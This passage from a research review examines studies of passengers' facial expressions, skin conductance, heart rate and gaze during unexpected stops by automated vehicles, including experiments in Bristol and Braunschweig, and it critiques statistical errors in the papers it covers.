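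The team could use recordings from 24 of the 32 participants. They excluded the others because their comfort ratings were inconsistent or because the software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, skin tone and looking down. A car that relied on such software could therefore serve some passengers worse than others.

| Result | Participants (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Neutral throughout both rides | 15 |
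| Some detectable reaction | 9 |
| Happy expression | 8 |
| Surprised expression | 4 |
| Fear as the dominant expression | 0 |

Some people showed both happiness and surprise. Only four of the 24 passengers showed surprise and none showed fear, so a car monitoring for either expression would have missed most of them. Smiles are also an unreliable warning sign, because passengers may smile from nerves, relief or enjoyment, and many participants said they enjoyed the experience.

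Across all the images, neutral expressions accounted for 92 percent of the total confidence, surprise for 0.8 percent and fear for 0.2 percent. These percentages are less informative than the counts of people, because brief expressions barely affect an average over a whole ride. If 4 of 24 people looked completely surprised for 2 seconds of a 40-second ride, surprise would account for only (4 / 24) × (2 / 40) ≈ 0.8 percent.

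The software might have missed fear, which it recognises relatively poorly and often labels as sadness or surprise. However, the researchers also compared the videos with the labels and comfort ratings and found no obvious expressions that the software had missed, so it is more likely that most people's faces hardly changed. A stronger check would use observers who do not know when the car braked.

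Repetition weakened the reactions further. Of the nine people who reacted, only one showed the same expression equally strongly the second time. Four reacted less strongly and four did not show a similar reaction, although their comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent. Facial expressions may therefore reflect surprise more than a lasting sense of danger.

Van Elburg and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier experiment in another moving simulator. Software classified about 31,000 images of passengers in critical driving situations. It labelled 94.3 percent as neutral, 4.4 percent as happy and 0.2 percent as surprised, and never detected fear. The Chemnitz team did find changes in some facial expressions, but only on average across 81 people.

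The participants knew they were in a simulator, and nobody pressed its emergency stop button, so a more frightening event might produce clearer expressions. They were also not riding with friends or family, and people may show more on their faces when someone is there to see it. The published facial analysis excludes the calm rides, so it cannot show how often the software would detect the same expressions in comfortable passengers.

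### Did skin conductance do better?

The team also measured skin conductance at the fingers and found that it differed between the calm and dynamic driving styles. They trained a neural network to predict the knob rating from the previous five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 point of a middling rating or within 2 points of an extreme one.

| Input | Average error on the 0–10 scale | Correct predictions |
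|---|---|---|
| Car's acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |
| Both, plus time to collision | 1.43 | 60.9% |

Adding skin conductance to acceleration raised the share of correct predictions by 2.2 percentage points but slightly increased the average error. Because the motion was identical for everyone, this model, like the Chemnitz model from 2025, could have learned how most people rated each moment of the ride. In a further test, the team predicted the ratings of people whose data had not been used to train the model. With skin conductance alone, predictions correlated positively with the ratings of all 14 people tested, and significantly for 11 of them, but the car's motion again predicted ratings much better. Skin conductance seems to contain some information about discomfort that faces do not, but not enough to replace asking passengers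 how they feel.

### Wrong songs and failed food orders

Passengers might also react visibly to smaller surprises. In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people who played a word game on a tablet in a simulated automated vehicle. The car displayed misleading alerts, and its voice assistant played the wrong music or mishandled food orders, but the car did not brake suddenly.

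The researchers designed the errors to cause surprise, confusion or frustration. To cause surprise, for example, the assistant played an artist whose name resembled the one requested. It played an unrelated artist to cause confusion, and kept switching to radio channels without music to cause frustration. Each participant completed three runs, one for each intended emotion, and each run included music, food and alerts. The system worked correctly twice, then made an error, then worked correctly again. By the third run, attentive participants could have guessed when the next error would come.

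Participants rated the errors as much more unexpected than the correct behaviour. They found the errors meant to cause surprise less unexpected than those meant to cause confusion or frustration, so "surprise" here refers to a fairly mild reaction to events much weaker than an emergency stop.

The team recorded the participants with three cameras, microphones and a fitness watch, but in this paper they analysed only the ratings and the facial data from one camera. They recorded the car's voice and the participants' voices on separate tracks, which makes it easier to measure when a person starts to speak. They plan to test whether speech improves the detection of unexpected behaviour.

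The team measured individual facial movements, such as raised eyebrows and parted lips, and head rotation, rather than labelling emotions. Several of these measures differed on average between errors, correct behaviour and a period of sitting still. Blinking and eyelid tightening helped distinguish surprise from confusion. Some people reacted only slightly or not at all, as in Leuven.

Lip parting differed most consistently between errors, correct behaviour and the baseline, when participants sat still. Talking may explain this, because participants gave the assistant spoken commands in the other two conditions. Errors meant to cause frustration could also have made them talk more, since the system repeatedly asked them to try again. Comparing only the moments when nobody was speaking would separate emotion from talking.

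The analysis also suits slow changes better than sudden ones. The researchers smoothed the facial data with a filter that removes most changes faster than 0.1 cycles a second. For a fluctuation of *f* cycles a second, the share that remains is:

share remaining = 1 / √[1 + (*f* / 0.1)⁸]

A fluctuation that repeats every five seconds has an *f* of 0.2, so the filter leaves only about one sixteenth of it. If the paper gives the filter setting correctly, a one-second look of surprise would almost disappear, and so would individual blinks. The differences in blinking must then reflect slower trends.

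Some differences may also be due to chance. For each facial movement and head rotation, the team calculated eight statistics, such as the average and the maximum. Their software, OpenFace, can rate the strength of 17 facial movements. With three head rotations, this makes 20 × 8 = 160 possible comparisons, of which about eight would reach the usual 5 percent threshold even if nothing had changed. The team listed only features with large effects, which reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

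Average differences might not be enough for a car to detect one passenger's surprise. Suppose a facial movement is, on average, half a standard deviation stronger after errors than after correct behaviour, and follows a bell curve in both cases. The best single cut-off would then classify only about 60 percent of moments correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Combining several movements could improve accuracy, but Ngo and colleagues did not test such a detector.

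As in Ulm, a VR headset would have hidden the eyebrows and eyelids. An eye tracker inside the headset can detect blinks, but an outside camera can record little more than the mouth, the part of the face most affected by speech.

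## The Bristol driverless pod: an unexpected stop on a real path

The passengers in Ulm, Graz, Chemnitz, Loughborough and Leuven knew they were in a laboratory. In Bristol, 37 people rode a real four-seat electric pod around a university campus, and the researchers told them it drove itself. In fact, an operator walked behind it, out of sight, and steered it by remote control. Alice Stephenson and colleagues at the University of the West of England describe this Wizard of Oz study in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* (2020).

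The passengers were 48 to 89 years old, with an average age of 68, and only two were under 60. None had experienced highly automated driving before. The team excluded people with epilepsy, neurological impairments or heart problems, so the results may not apply to frailer passengers. The study was part of Flourish, a £5.5 million project. According to UWE Bristol's *UK's first study into driverless cars for older people*, Flourish was the only project funded by the government agency Innovate UK that focused on older people. Automated vehicles could help people who have given up driving. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that most research on why people distrust these vehicles had relied on surveys.

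### Two kinds of stop

Each person took six rides at a walking pace of 3 to 5 mph (5 to 8 km/h), lasting about an hour in total. Before each ride they entered an assigned destination, such as the post office, on a touchscreen. During the ride the screen showed a map, the pod's speed and a stop button. A safety attendant was also in the pod, but the researchers had asked the passenger and attendant not to talk, so the experiment provides no data on spontaneous speech.

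On one ride, a marshal answered a mobile phone and walked in front of the pod. The operator stopped it, and a message announced that the vehicle had detected a hazard and would continue shortly. Once the marshal moved away, the pod set off again without any action by the passenger. Several marshals accompanied the pod, so some passengers may have realised that the person with the phone was a marshal and found the hazard less convincing.

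On another ride, the pod made a planned stop at a place the passenger had entered beforehand. One message announced the stop a few seconds in advance and another confirmed the arrival. The passenger then had to press a button to continue. The planned stop came on the first, third or fourth ride and the unexpected one on the second or fifth, so nobody encountered the hazard on their first ride.

### Thirty seconds before and after

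The passengers wore an E4 wristband on their non-dominant wrist. Mismatched clocks can spoil recordings from several devices, so the researchers linked the wristband's clock to the video from the eye-tracking glasses. A button on the wristband was pressed in front of the glasses' camera, which lit a small lamp visible in the video and stored the time in the wristband's data.

Stephenson and colleagues reduced the readings to one value a second and converted them to z-scores. They then compared the average for the 30 seconds before each stop with the average for the 30 seconds after. They do not say which part of the recording they used to calculate each person's mean and standard deviation, so readers cannot convert the z-scores back into microsiemens or beats a minute.

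A 30-second average suits slow changes but understates brief ones. If a passenger's skin conductance rises by 1 standard deviation for six seconds and then returns to its previous level, the average rises by only 6 / 30 = 0.2 standard deviations.

The team had usable physiological data from 30 people. Stephenson's doctoral thesis, *Applied and laboratory-based autonomic and neurophysiological monitoring during sustained attention tasks* (2021), describes the same experiment in more detail. She left out heart rate variability because the wristband missed many heartbeats.

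| Average z-score | 30 s before | 30 s after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, unexpected stop | −0.05 | 0.16 | +0.21 |
| Skin conductance, planned stop | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Heart rate, unexpected stop | −0.13 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Heart rate, planned stop | −0.15 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Skin conductance rose significantly after the unexpected stop (p = 0.043) but not after the planned one. The two changes differed significantly, by 0.36 (p = 0.019), and about two fifths of that difference came from a slight fall after the planned stop.

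The average rise hides large differences between people. With 30 people, a p-value of 0.043 corresponds to a *t* value of about 2.12, which gives the spread of the individual changes:

standard deviation of changes = 0.21 × √30 / 2.12 ≈ 0.54

If the changes in skin conductance follow a bell curve, about 35 percent of passengers showed no rise. A car that relied on skin conductance to detect alarming stops would miss many of them.

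Heart rate did not change reliably after either stop. Passengers may still have reacted, because the opposite effects of orienting and stress on heart rate could have cancelled out.

### The F value that does not fit

The paper contains an error in its main physiological result. To test whether skin conductance changed differently at the two stops, Stephenson and colleagues calculated an F value, which compares the size of an effect with the variation expected by chance. They print F = 0.98, p = 0.019 and a partial eta squared of 0.176, and these three numbers cannot all be right. The F value and partial eta squared are related as follows:

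partial η² = (F × *df*₁) / (F × *df*₁ + *df*₂)

The two degrees of freedom, *df*₁ and *df*₂, depend on the number of conditions and people, and here they are 1 and 29. Solving for F gives:

F = (0.176 × 29) / (1 − 0.176) = 5.104 / 0.824 ≈ 6.2

The printed F value of 0.98 is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed p-value and effect size agree with each other but not with it. An F value of 6.2 gives the printed p-value of 0.019, whereas 0.98 would give a partial eta squared of only 0.03 and a p-value of about 0.33, far from significant. Stephenson's thesis repeats the 0.98 with the same p-value, so the error probably passed from one text to the other. For the main gaze result, the formula does reproduce the printed effect size of 0.532.

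### Why did skin conductance rise?

The force of braking is unlikely to have caused the rise in skin conductance. The pod was travelling at 5 mph, so its speed changed by only 2.2 metres per second, compared with about 3.1 on the Graz sled. Even at 0.5 g, it would have stopped in less than half a second and about half a metre. The planned stop also began at walking pace, and skin conductance did not rise there. However, the paper does not report how hard the operator braked. If the operator braked more sharply for the marshal than at the planned stop, the jolt may have contributed.

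Surprise and the sight of a person in front of the pod are more plausible causes. The experiment cannot separate them, because the passengers never experienced a sudden stop on an empty path or a planned stop with someone in the way. Lack of control may also matter. *Multi-Sensor Based State Prediction for Personal Mobility Vehicles* notes that car passengers show more arousal than drivers, and suggests that the same could be true in small personal vehicles.

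The messages also differed. An announcement that the pod had detected a hazard could alarm passengers who had not noticed one, or reassure those who had. A later experiment in Stephenson's thesis is weak evidence that messages alone have little effect. She showed 28 young adults in a simulator two kinds of message before their car slowed, one about their bodily state and one about the speed limit, and neither affected their arousal. But neither message warned of danger, and the participants were on average about 48 years younger than those in the pod.

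The button press at the planned stop cannot easily explain the result. Pressing a button involves movement and a decision, which would tend to raise skin conductance, but it did not rise at that stop. Wrist movement also did not differ significantly between the stops. But the button let passengers decide when to leave, while those stopped by the marshal had to wait for the pod, which may have kept them tense.

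### Where the passengers looked

The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data from 26 people. The team excluded the other 11 because of technical faults, too few readings or eye conditions such as cataracts. Eye tracking may therefore work less well for older passengers. The researchers divided what passengers saw into the screen, the central view ahead and the peripheral view to the sides, and counted the fixations on each.

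| Share of fixations | Unexpected stop | Planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Central view | 46.5% | 20.7% |
| Screen | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Peripheral view | 12.5% | 17.8% |

The differences for the central view and the screen were both significant (p < 0.001). At the unexpected stop, passengers looked mainly at the path, where the marshal was. At the planned stop, they looked mainly at the screen, which showed that they had arrived and displayed the button they had to press. The contrast therefore reflects passengers' need to use the screen at the planned stop as well as the attention they gave to the hazard at the unexpected one.

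The percentages also combine the 30 seconds before the message, the time it was on the screen (up to about 15 seconds) and the 30 seconds afterwards, so they don't measure how gaze changed when the pod stopped. Some of the difference may have existed before the marshal appeared.

The team tested for changes over time but averaged the three areas together, so the test cannot detect a shift of gaze from one area to another. Suppose a passenger makes 80 percent of fixations on the screen and 10 percent on the central view before the stop, then 10 percent on the screen and 80 percent on the central view afterwards, with none on the periphery. The average across the three areas is 30 percent both times, even though the passenger has looked up from the screen to the path. The non-significant result for fixation counts is therefore not evidence that people looked at the same things before and after.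 A better test would compare the share of fixations on the central view before and after each stop.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the unexpected stop narrowed visual attention, and Bhide and colleagues link the result to anxiety. The fixation shares give little support for narrowing. The area with the most fixations received 46.5 percent of them at the unexpected stop and 52.6 percent at the planned one, so passengers looked in different places but their gaze was no more concentrated. They may still have scanned a smaller part of the central view, but the analysis could not detect this because it treats that view as a single area.

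The time passengers spent looking at each area shows the same pattern, with 30.0 percent on the central view at the unexpected stop and 12.0 percent at the planned one. However, the three areas account for about 90 percent of fixations but only 53 percent of the time. If the time shares are percentages of total fixation time, as the paper describes, fixations outside the three areas must have lasted about eight times as long as those inside them. More likely, the team divided by the length of the whole period, including blinks, eye movements and lost data. This would lower all the shares but should not reverse the contrast between the stops.

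### Gaze in other unexpected manoeuvres

Passengers in Bristol had little to look at except the path and the screen, but many passengers of automated vehicles will be using a phone. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a virtual automated car that, among other events, yielded to a pedestrian. Participants watched the road during some events and used a smartphone during others. The researchers note that someone looking at a phone may miss the cause of the car's behaviour, which a person watching the road can see. They used an eye tracker to measure pupil size rather than to compare where people looked, so the study does not show how quickly phone users look up.

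People also look at the road more when they may have to act. In a driving simulation, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers shifted their gaze to the surroundings more often when control passed between them and the car. The Bristol passengers did not have to act, but they still looked mainly at the path when the marshal blocked it.

*Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (2025) is the closest comparison in a real car. Palatinus and colleagues took 41 adults around a test track in Hungary at up to 60 km/h. The car swerved around dummies of a deer and a child instead of stopping. Each person rode once with a human driver and once in self-driving mode, in which the car replayed a human driver's recorded movements.

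Eye-movement data, usable for 34 people, showed more varied movements around the deer than on the open track, but not around the child, which passengers could see well in advance on a straight section. This suggests that surprise matters more than the object, but the swerve also moved people's heads, so their eyes had to compensate. By the second lap, passengers could also guess where the dummies would be. The researchers did not analyse what people fixated on, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the Bristol finding about the central view. The brain recordings, usable for 32 people, showed no rise in arousal.

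Passengers' gaze is a poor guide to how anxious they feel. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared passengers' gaze with that of a researcher who had viewed the same scenes. In 117 observations, the distance between the passenger's gaze and the researcher's had almost no correlation with reported anxiety (−0.07). Eye movements had a weak negative correlation with perceived safety (−0.25). A passenger who stares at a hazard may be frightened or may want to know why the car has stopped.

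The kind of vehicle may affect gaze even when nothing unexpected happens. *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies*, an earlier study of 38 people by Palatinus's group, found that eye movements varied less when a car drove itself than when a human drove. This difference did not appear in the 2025 experiment, possibly because the newer car closely imitated a human driver.

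The only evidence on age is indirect. Stephenson describes a 2019 experiment by Strauch and colleagues in which passengers with an average age of 23 looked at safety-relevant areas more often when an automated vehicle joined a highway than during the rest of the trip. Older and younger passengers may therefore look in similar places when a situation becomes critical. However, joining a highway is very different from stopping for a pedestrian, and nobody has compared the two age groups in the pod.

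### High trust alongside raised arousal

Passengers' average trust in the pod rose from 7.11 out of 10 before the rides to 9.16 after the ride with the unexpected stop and 9.00 after the ride with the planned one. The difference between the two rides was not significant, but a small effect of the unexpected stop would be hard to detect with ratings this close to the maximum.

Ratings of the pod's reliability were similarly high. The paper gives an average of 10.00 after all six rides, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Both figures cannot be right, because the scale ends at 10, so an average of 10.00 would mean everyone answered 10 and the standard deviation was zero. Stephenson's thesis gives the average as 9.30.

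A longer questionnaire in the thesis suggests a smaller gain in trust. The average score rose from 3.39 to 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is 4.5 percent of the range, compared with 21 percent for the single question asked before and after all the rides. Frustration also rose, from 5.4 to 10.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, but remained low.

Passengers rated each ride aloud to a researcher, so politeness may have raised the scores. Politeness is unlikely to fully explain them, because passengers also gave an average rating of 9.22 on paper at the end.

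High trust is consistent with raised skin conductance here because the two measures describe different moments. Skin conductance rose when the marshal stepped out and passengers did not yet know whether the pod would stop, but they rated their trust after it had stopped safely and finished the journey. A lever like the one in Chemnitz could have shown whether trust dipped in between.

In their comments, 12 of the 37 passengers expressed unease about the unexpected stop, including one who was nervous that the pod would not stop and wanted a horn. Three expressed ease or confidence, and the rest noted only that the pod had detected the hazard and stopped. Nobody pressed the stop button on the screen, but this is weak evidence of calm, since the pod was already stopping and an attendant with an emergency button sat beside the passengers.

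Stephenson and colleagues do not report whether skin conductance rose more in the 12 uneasy passengers than in the others. A larger rise in the uneasy passengers would probably reflect worry about the pod, while a similar rise in both groups would suggest surprise or curiosity.

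## The Braunschweig test car: abrupt braking on a real drive, with and without an explanation

In Braunschweig, Germany, researchers made an ordinary car stop abruptly mid-journey for no visible reason, whereas the Bristol pod moved at walking pace and stopped for a person its passengers could see. Brandebusemeyer, Ihme and Bosch describe in *Travelers’ information need in automated vehicles* how 37 passengers reacted and whether it helped to tell them why the car had stopped. Brandebusemeyer's (2022) master's thesis on the same experiment, *A psychophysiological analysis of a person’s need for information*, adds the skin conductance results and fuller figures.

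### A trip to exchange a book

The German Aerospace Center's test car, a Volkswagen Passat, could drive the route by itself. Shortly before the study, a large construction site opened on the route, so a person had to drive. Participants sat in the back, behind a partition that hid the driver and blocked their view ahead. The researchers showed them a video of the car driving itself and told them that the person at the wheel was there only for safety. All participants said afterwards that they had believed this.

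Participants were 33 years old on average. They imagined that a fault at work had left them with three free hours, and went to exchange a book at a public bookcase. They booked the car on a smartphone, rode most of the way and walked to the bookcase. They then walked to another pick-up point and rode back. The rides took about 30 minutes and covered about 15 km.

On the way back, the car turned into a parking area beside the road, stopped abruptly and stayed there for about a minute. Later it left the planned route for a detour of about a kilometre. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues do not report how hard the car braked.

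A tablet displayed an error notice at both events. At the stop, the notice read "A problem was detected. Error code: 352". Eighteen passengers saw only the error notice, while the other 19 then read that the car was stopping to synchronise its GPS data and would continue soon. The driver triggered the messages by hand, at the start of the event or a few seconds later.

The sensors were well placed, with an ECG belt on the chest and electrodes on both palms, but some failed. The team had usable heart data from 23 people and skin conductance data from 29 at the stop. Some captions in the thesis give 31, the number for the detour. Passengers also rated their well-being from 1 to 10 on a smartphone slider, which produced 30 usable recordings, and all 37 filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

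### Heart, skin and ratings

The researchers compared three periods of equal length. The middle one ran from just before the car turned into the parking area until it set off again. They expressed heart rate as a variant of the z-score:

heart rate score = (heart rate − person's median) / person's median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a person's readings from their median, here calculated over two stretches of the outward ride. It is less sensitive to extreme readings than the standard deviation and about two thirds as large when the readings follow a bell curve.

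| Average | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate score | 0.05 | −1.03 | −0.56 |
| RMSSD divided by average beat interval | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skin conductance level, relative to the person's usual range | 9.38 | 9.80 | 9.28 |
| Number of skin conductance responses | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.17 |
| Well-being (1–10) | 9.04 | 7.95 | 8.64 |

Heart rate fell by 1.08 on this scale, or about 0.7 ordinary standard deviations (p < 0.001), and stayed below its earlier level after the stop. It fell in 20 of the 23 passengers. If a rise and a fall were equally likely for each passenger, 20 or more falls would occur in only about one in 4,000 experiments.

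Heart rate variability did not change significantly. The averages in the table are rounded, which could hide a moderate change. With an average of 800 milliseconds between heartbeats, a value of 0.04 could mean an RMSSD anywhere from 28 to 36 milliseconds.

Brandebusemeyer concludes in the thesis that the stop made passengers sweat more, but the evidence is weak. Neither skin conductance level (p = 0.34) nor the number of skin conductance responses (p = 0.61) rose significantly from before the stop to during it. Both were significantly lower afterwards. The overall test for the level was highly significant, but its seven degrees of freedom suggest that it tested both the average change and how much passengers differed in their changes. It could therefore give a very small p-value even if the average hardly changed.

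The analysis could also have missed a brief reaction. Skin responses also occur spontaneously, so one extra response to the braking would barely stand out in a period of about a minute. Brandebusemeyer also discarded responses that coincided with strong wrist movement, which hard braking causes.

The effect is clearer in the ratings. Well-being dropped by 1.1 points and had not fully recovered in the period after the stop. Passengers still rated the stop at almost 8 out of 10, which does not suggest terror.

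### Why did the heart slow?

Passengers had walked to and from the bookcase and got back into the car only two to three minutes before the stop, so their hearts may simply have been recovering from the walk. Brandebusemeyer discusses this problem in the thesis, but the published paper leaves it out.

The averages give a rough idea of how much the walk matters. The heart rate score was 0.05 before the stop, −1.03 during it, −0.56 afterwards and −0.53 just before the detour. The last two values are almost equal, so heart rate had probably settled by then. The walk does not explain well the temporary dip of at least 0.47 (from −0.56 to −1.03). The average curve also drops abruptly as the stop begins, whereas recovery from a walk should be gradual.

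Another possible cause is that the car was standing still. Passengers in a moving car keep adjusting their posture to bends and bumps, and can relax when it stops. The researchers reject this explanation because speed and heart rate had almost no correlation on the outward ride (0.07) and only a weak one around the stop (0.26). But a correlation from ordinary driving is weak evidence about a minute at a standstill. The planned stop in Bristol is a better comparison. Heart rate hardly changed there, but the pod moved at walking pace, so passengers had little motion to resist even before it stopped. One of the baseline stretches in Braunschweig included traffic lights, so the team may already have recordings of ordinary halts that could show whether standing still has this effect.

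The orienting response slows the heart only briefly, so it fits the abrupt start of the dip but not its length. The curve stays low for the whole halt. A drop lasting only ten seconds would have to be about 6.5 on this scale to lower the one-minute average by 1.08. But attention can last longer when a threat persists. Brandebusemeyer cites research by Bradley and Lang in which people who expected an electric shock had slower hearts and higher skin conductance for as long as the threat continued. Passengers in a car that has stopped without an obvious cause may likewise stay alert until it moves again.

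A third explanation is that the heart slows as a person prepares to act, which is how Beggiato and colleagues explained the slowing in the Chemnitz truck approaches. If so, the heart should speed up again once the person acts. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) supports this prediction, describing faster heartbeats when people took over control from a car, especially in heavy traffic. Heart rate did not rebound significantly in Braunschweig, which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues count against the explanation. This objection is weak, because the passengers had nothing to do and so never reached the stage at which the heart should speed up.

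The researchers favour the explanation that the heart slowed because passengers froze in fear. According to a review by Kreibig, which they rely on, an imminent threat slows the heart, leaves heart rate variability unchanged and raises skin conductance. The Braunschweig data match the review on heart rate and its variability but not on skin conductance, at least compared with the period before the stop. The unchanged variability is also hard to explain by freezing, in which parasympathetic activity outweighs sympathetic activity. RMSSD, the measure of variability, mainly reflects parasympathetic activity, so one would expect it to rise.

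As further evidence of fear, they point to seven of the 37 passengers, who wrote about the stop that they wanted to know whether they had to do something. This shows that these passengers felt involved, but it fits preparation for action just as well as fear. The wrist sensors recorded movement, which could show whether passengers really sat still, but the thesis uses these data only to remove errors.

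Fear is therefore the least convincing of these explanations. Recovery from the walk probably caused part of the fall, and attention to an unexplained stop probably caused much of the rest. Sitting in a stationary car may also have contributed, but how much is unknown.

### Does harder braking raise the heart rate?

Two experiments with drivers seem to contradict the Braunschweig result. In *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026) had 30 people drive an Audi towards a traffic light that turned yellow at varying distances. For every additional 1 m/s² of braking, what the researchers call heart rate elevation increased by an average of 1.17 beats a minute. By that figure, a stop at 0.8 g would raise heart rate by about 6 beats a minute more than one at 0.3 g.

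The measure cannot show whether the heart sped up, because it is a range:

heart rate elevation = highest heart rate in the run − lowest heart rate in the run

A fall in heart rate from 80 to 72 beats a minute gives a range of 8, as does a rise from 80 to 88. Sensor errors caused by sudden movement would also widen the range. Heart rate varied more in harder stops, which is compatible with the slowing in Braunschweig.

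The drivers' ratings are more informative. They rated each stop from 5 (very comfortable) to 1 (very stressful). The statistical boundaries between neighbouring ratings were 0.41, 0.52, 0.77 and 0.93 g, so drivers would typically rate a 0.5 g stop 4 and a 0.8 g stop 2. They disagreed most about stops between about 0.46 and 0.61 g. Khoshkdahan and colleagues warn that passengers may react quite differently because they do not control the car.

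Sahar, Elbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Grip Force on Steering Wheel as a Measure of Stress*, used a measure that does have a direction. They analysed 20 male students who drove at 50 or 60 km/h and braked to a halt within 15 to 40 metres. At constant deceleration, this takes between 0.25 and 0.94 g. The team averaged heart rate over 30 seconds centred on the hardest moment of braking, and found that it rose with peak deceleration *D*, measured in g:

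heart rate ≈ 84.6 × e^(0.097 × *D*)

The formula gives 87.1 beats a minute for a 0.3 g stop and 91.4 for a 0.8 g stop, but it only compares hard stops with gentle ones. Every driver's heart could beat more slowly during braking than before it, and still beat faster in hard stops than in gentle ones. Half of the 30 seconds also came before the peak, when drivers were getting up to speed and preparing to stop at the right place. They also had to press the pedal harder in the shorter stops, which takes physical effort that passengers don't make.

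Drivers also gripped the wheel more tightly when the car braked harder. Sahar and colleagues suggest that grip could measure stress, even in passengers holding a phone. However, people hold on tighter when braking throws them forward, whether or not they are stressed. The correlation between maximum grip and heart rate was also only 0.04. The team reports this as significant, but the method they describe, with 12 stops for each of 20 people, would give a standard error of about 0.07, so the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero.

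Heart rate does not track danger reliably, even over a longer ride. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people in a high-risk condition at one point had higher heart rates (88 to 91 beats a minute) than those in a low-risk condition (84 to 86). Later, on a busy straight road, the low-risk group had the higher heart rates.

### What the explanation changed

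In the questionnaire, the Braunschweig passengers rated three statements about the stop from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Statement | Given a reason (19) | Error notice only (18) |
|---|---|---|
| The display helped me understand the car's actions | 4.00 | 2.28 |
| I felt insecure because information was missing | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| I wished for more information | 3.16 | 3.89 |

All three differences were significant, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would raise the p-value for insecurity from 0.017 to 0.033, and for wanting more information from 0.035 to 0.07, which is no longer significant. The test statistic for insecurity means that a randomly chosen passenger who got no explanation would be more insecure than a randomly chosen passenger who got one about 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

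The groups also differed in gender balance. Ten of the 19 passengers who received a reason were women, compared with one of the 18 who did not. A random draw would put so few women in the second group about once in 500 times, so the assignment was probably not random. Men and women may differ in how they react to abrupt braking or in how readily they admit to feeling insecure, and any such difference is confounded with the effect of the explanation. The bias could be in either direction. Brandebusemeyer cites a US survey in which men expected more of automated vehicles than women did. A similar difference among these passengers would make the explanation look less effective than it was.

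Everyone first saw an error code, which can itself be alarming, so the experiment did not compare an explanation with silence. The explanation also included a promise that the journey would continue. Part of the benefit may have come from relieving alarm that the error code had caused.

Ratings during the ride are less conclusive than the questionnaire. Well-being fell by 0.73 points in passengers who received a reason and by 1.51 in the others. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, either overall or while the message was on the screen. The researchers did not test whether one group's ratings fell further than the other's, which is what the explanation should have affected. Six recordings stopped around the events, possibly because those passengers had closed the navigation screen to look for information. Brandebusemeyer suspects these passengers may have been among the most troubled.

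Brandebusemeyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that passengers who received a reason regained their enjoyment before the detour, while the others did not. This conclusion depends largely on a group difference in the detour ratings, which they report as significant. The thesis reports χ² = 0.5432 with one degree of freedom and p = 0.0461. The correct p-value for that χ² is 0.461, so the decimal point was probably misplaced and the difference is far from significant. Individual ratings did fluctuate less in the group that received reasons (p = 0.0016), which gives some support to the idea that the ride felt steadier to them.

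Heart rate during the stop did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 11 and 12 people in them, this is weak evidence that explanations don't affect heart rate. The average heart rate scores were −1.26 with a reason and −1.00 without, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 0.6. That range includes an effect as large as the entire slowing of the heart. The team would have needed about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half that size.

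### What to say, and when

Much of the research on explaining automatic braking stems from *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). Sixty-four students drove a simulator that sometimes braked by itself for obstacles and pedestrians. A voice told some of them what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead") and some both, while the rest heard nothing.

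Students accepted the car more when they heard a reason for its actions. Those who heard both what the car was doing and why drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only what it was doing. According to Koo and colleagues, hearing both also made drivers more anxious and annoyed, because it gave them too much to process.

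The paper describes the emotion scores as averages of ratings from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning better feelings, yet it gives 15.57 for the group that felt worst and 11.75 for the group that felt best. These figures make sense if they are sums of three ratings of negative feelings. The p-value for this result is printed as less than 0.001 but should be about 0.02. The conclusion may still be right, but it is based only on questionnaires from 16 people per group, with no physiological measurements.

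The Braunschweig message also combined what the car was doing with why, and there was no sign that this annoyed anyone. Passengers have more attention to spare than drivers, so a message that overloads a driver may suit them. After the stop, 10 of the 18 passengers who had not been given a reason asked for more context, as did 3 of the 19 who had. One passenger suggested a button for further information, which would let curious passengers read more without burdening the others.

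The timing of an explanation also matters. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes an experiment in which a car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, asked for permission or gave no explanation. Explanations increased trust only if they came before the action. According to Brandebusemeyer's summary of the research, the early explanation came seven seconds before the action and also produced the least anxiety. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a dissertation with two simulator experiments and two on public roads, also found that advance alerts eased anxiety.

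This advice is hard to follow in an emergency. At 35 km/h a car covers 68 metres in seven seconds, and if it detects an obstacle that far ahead, it can slow down gently. Sudden braking leaves time for a warning of about a second at most, so any real explanation has to come afterwards. In research that Brandebusemeyer summarises, explanations given after the event improved people's understanding of what had happened, but not their trust.

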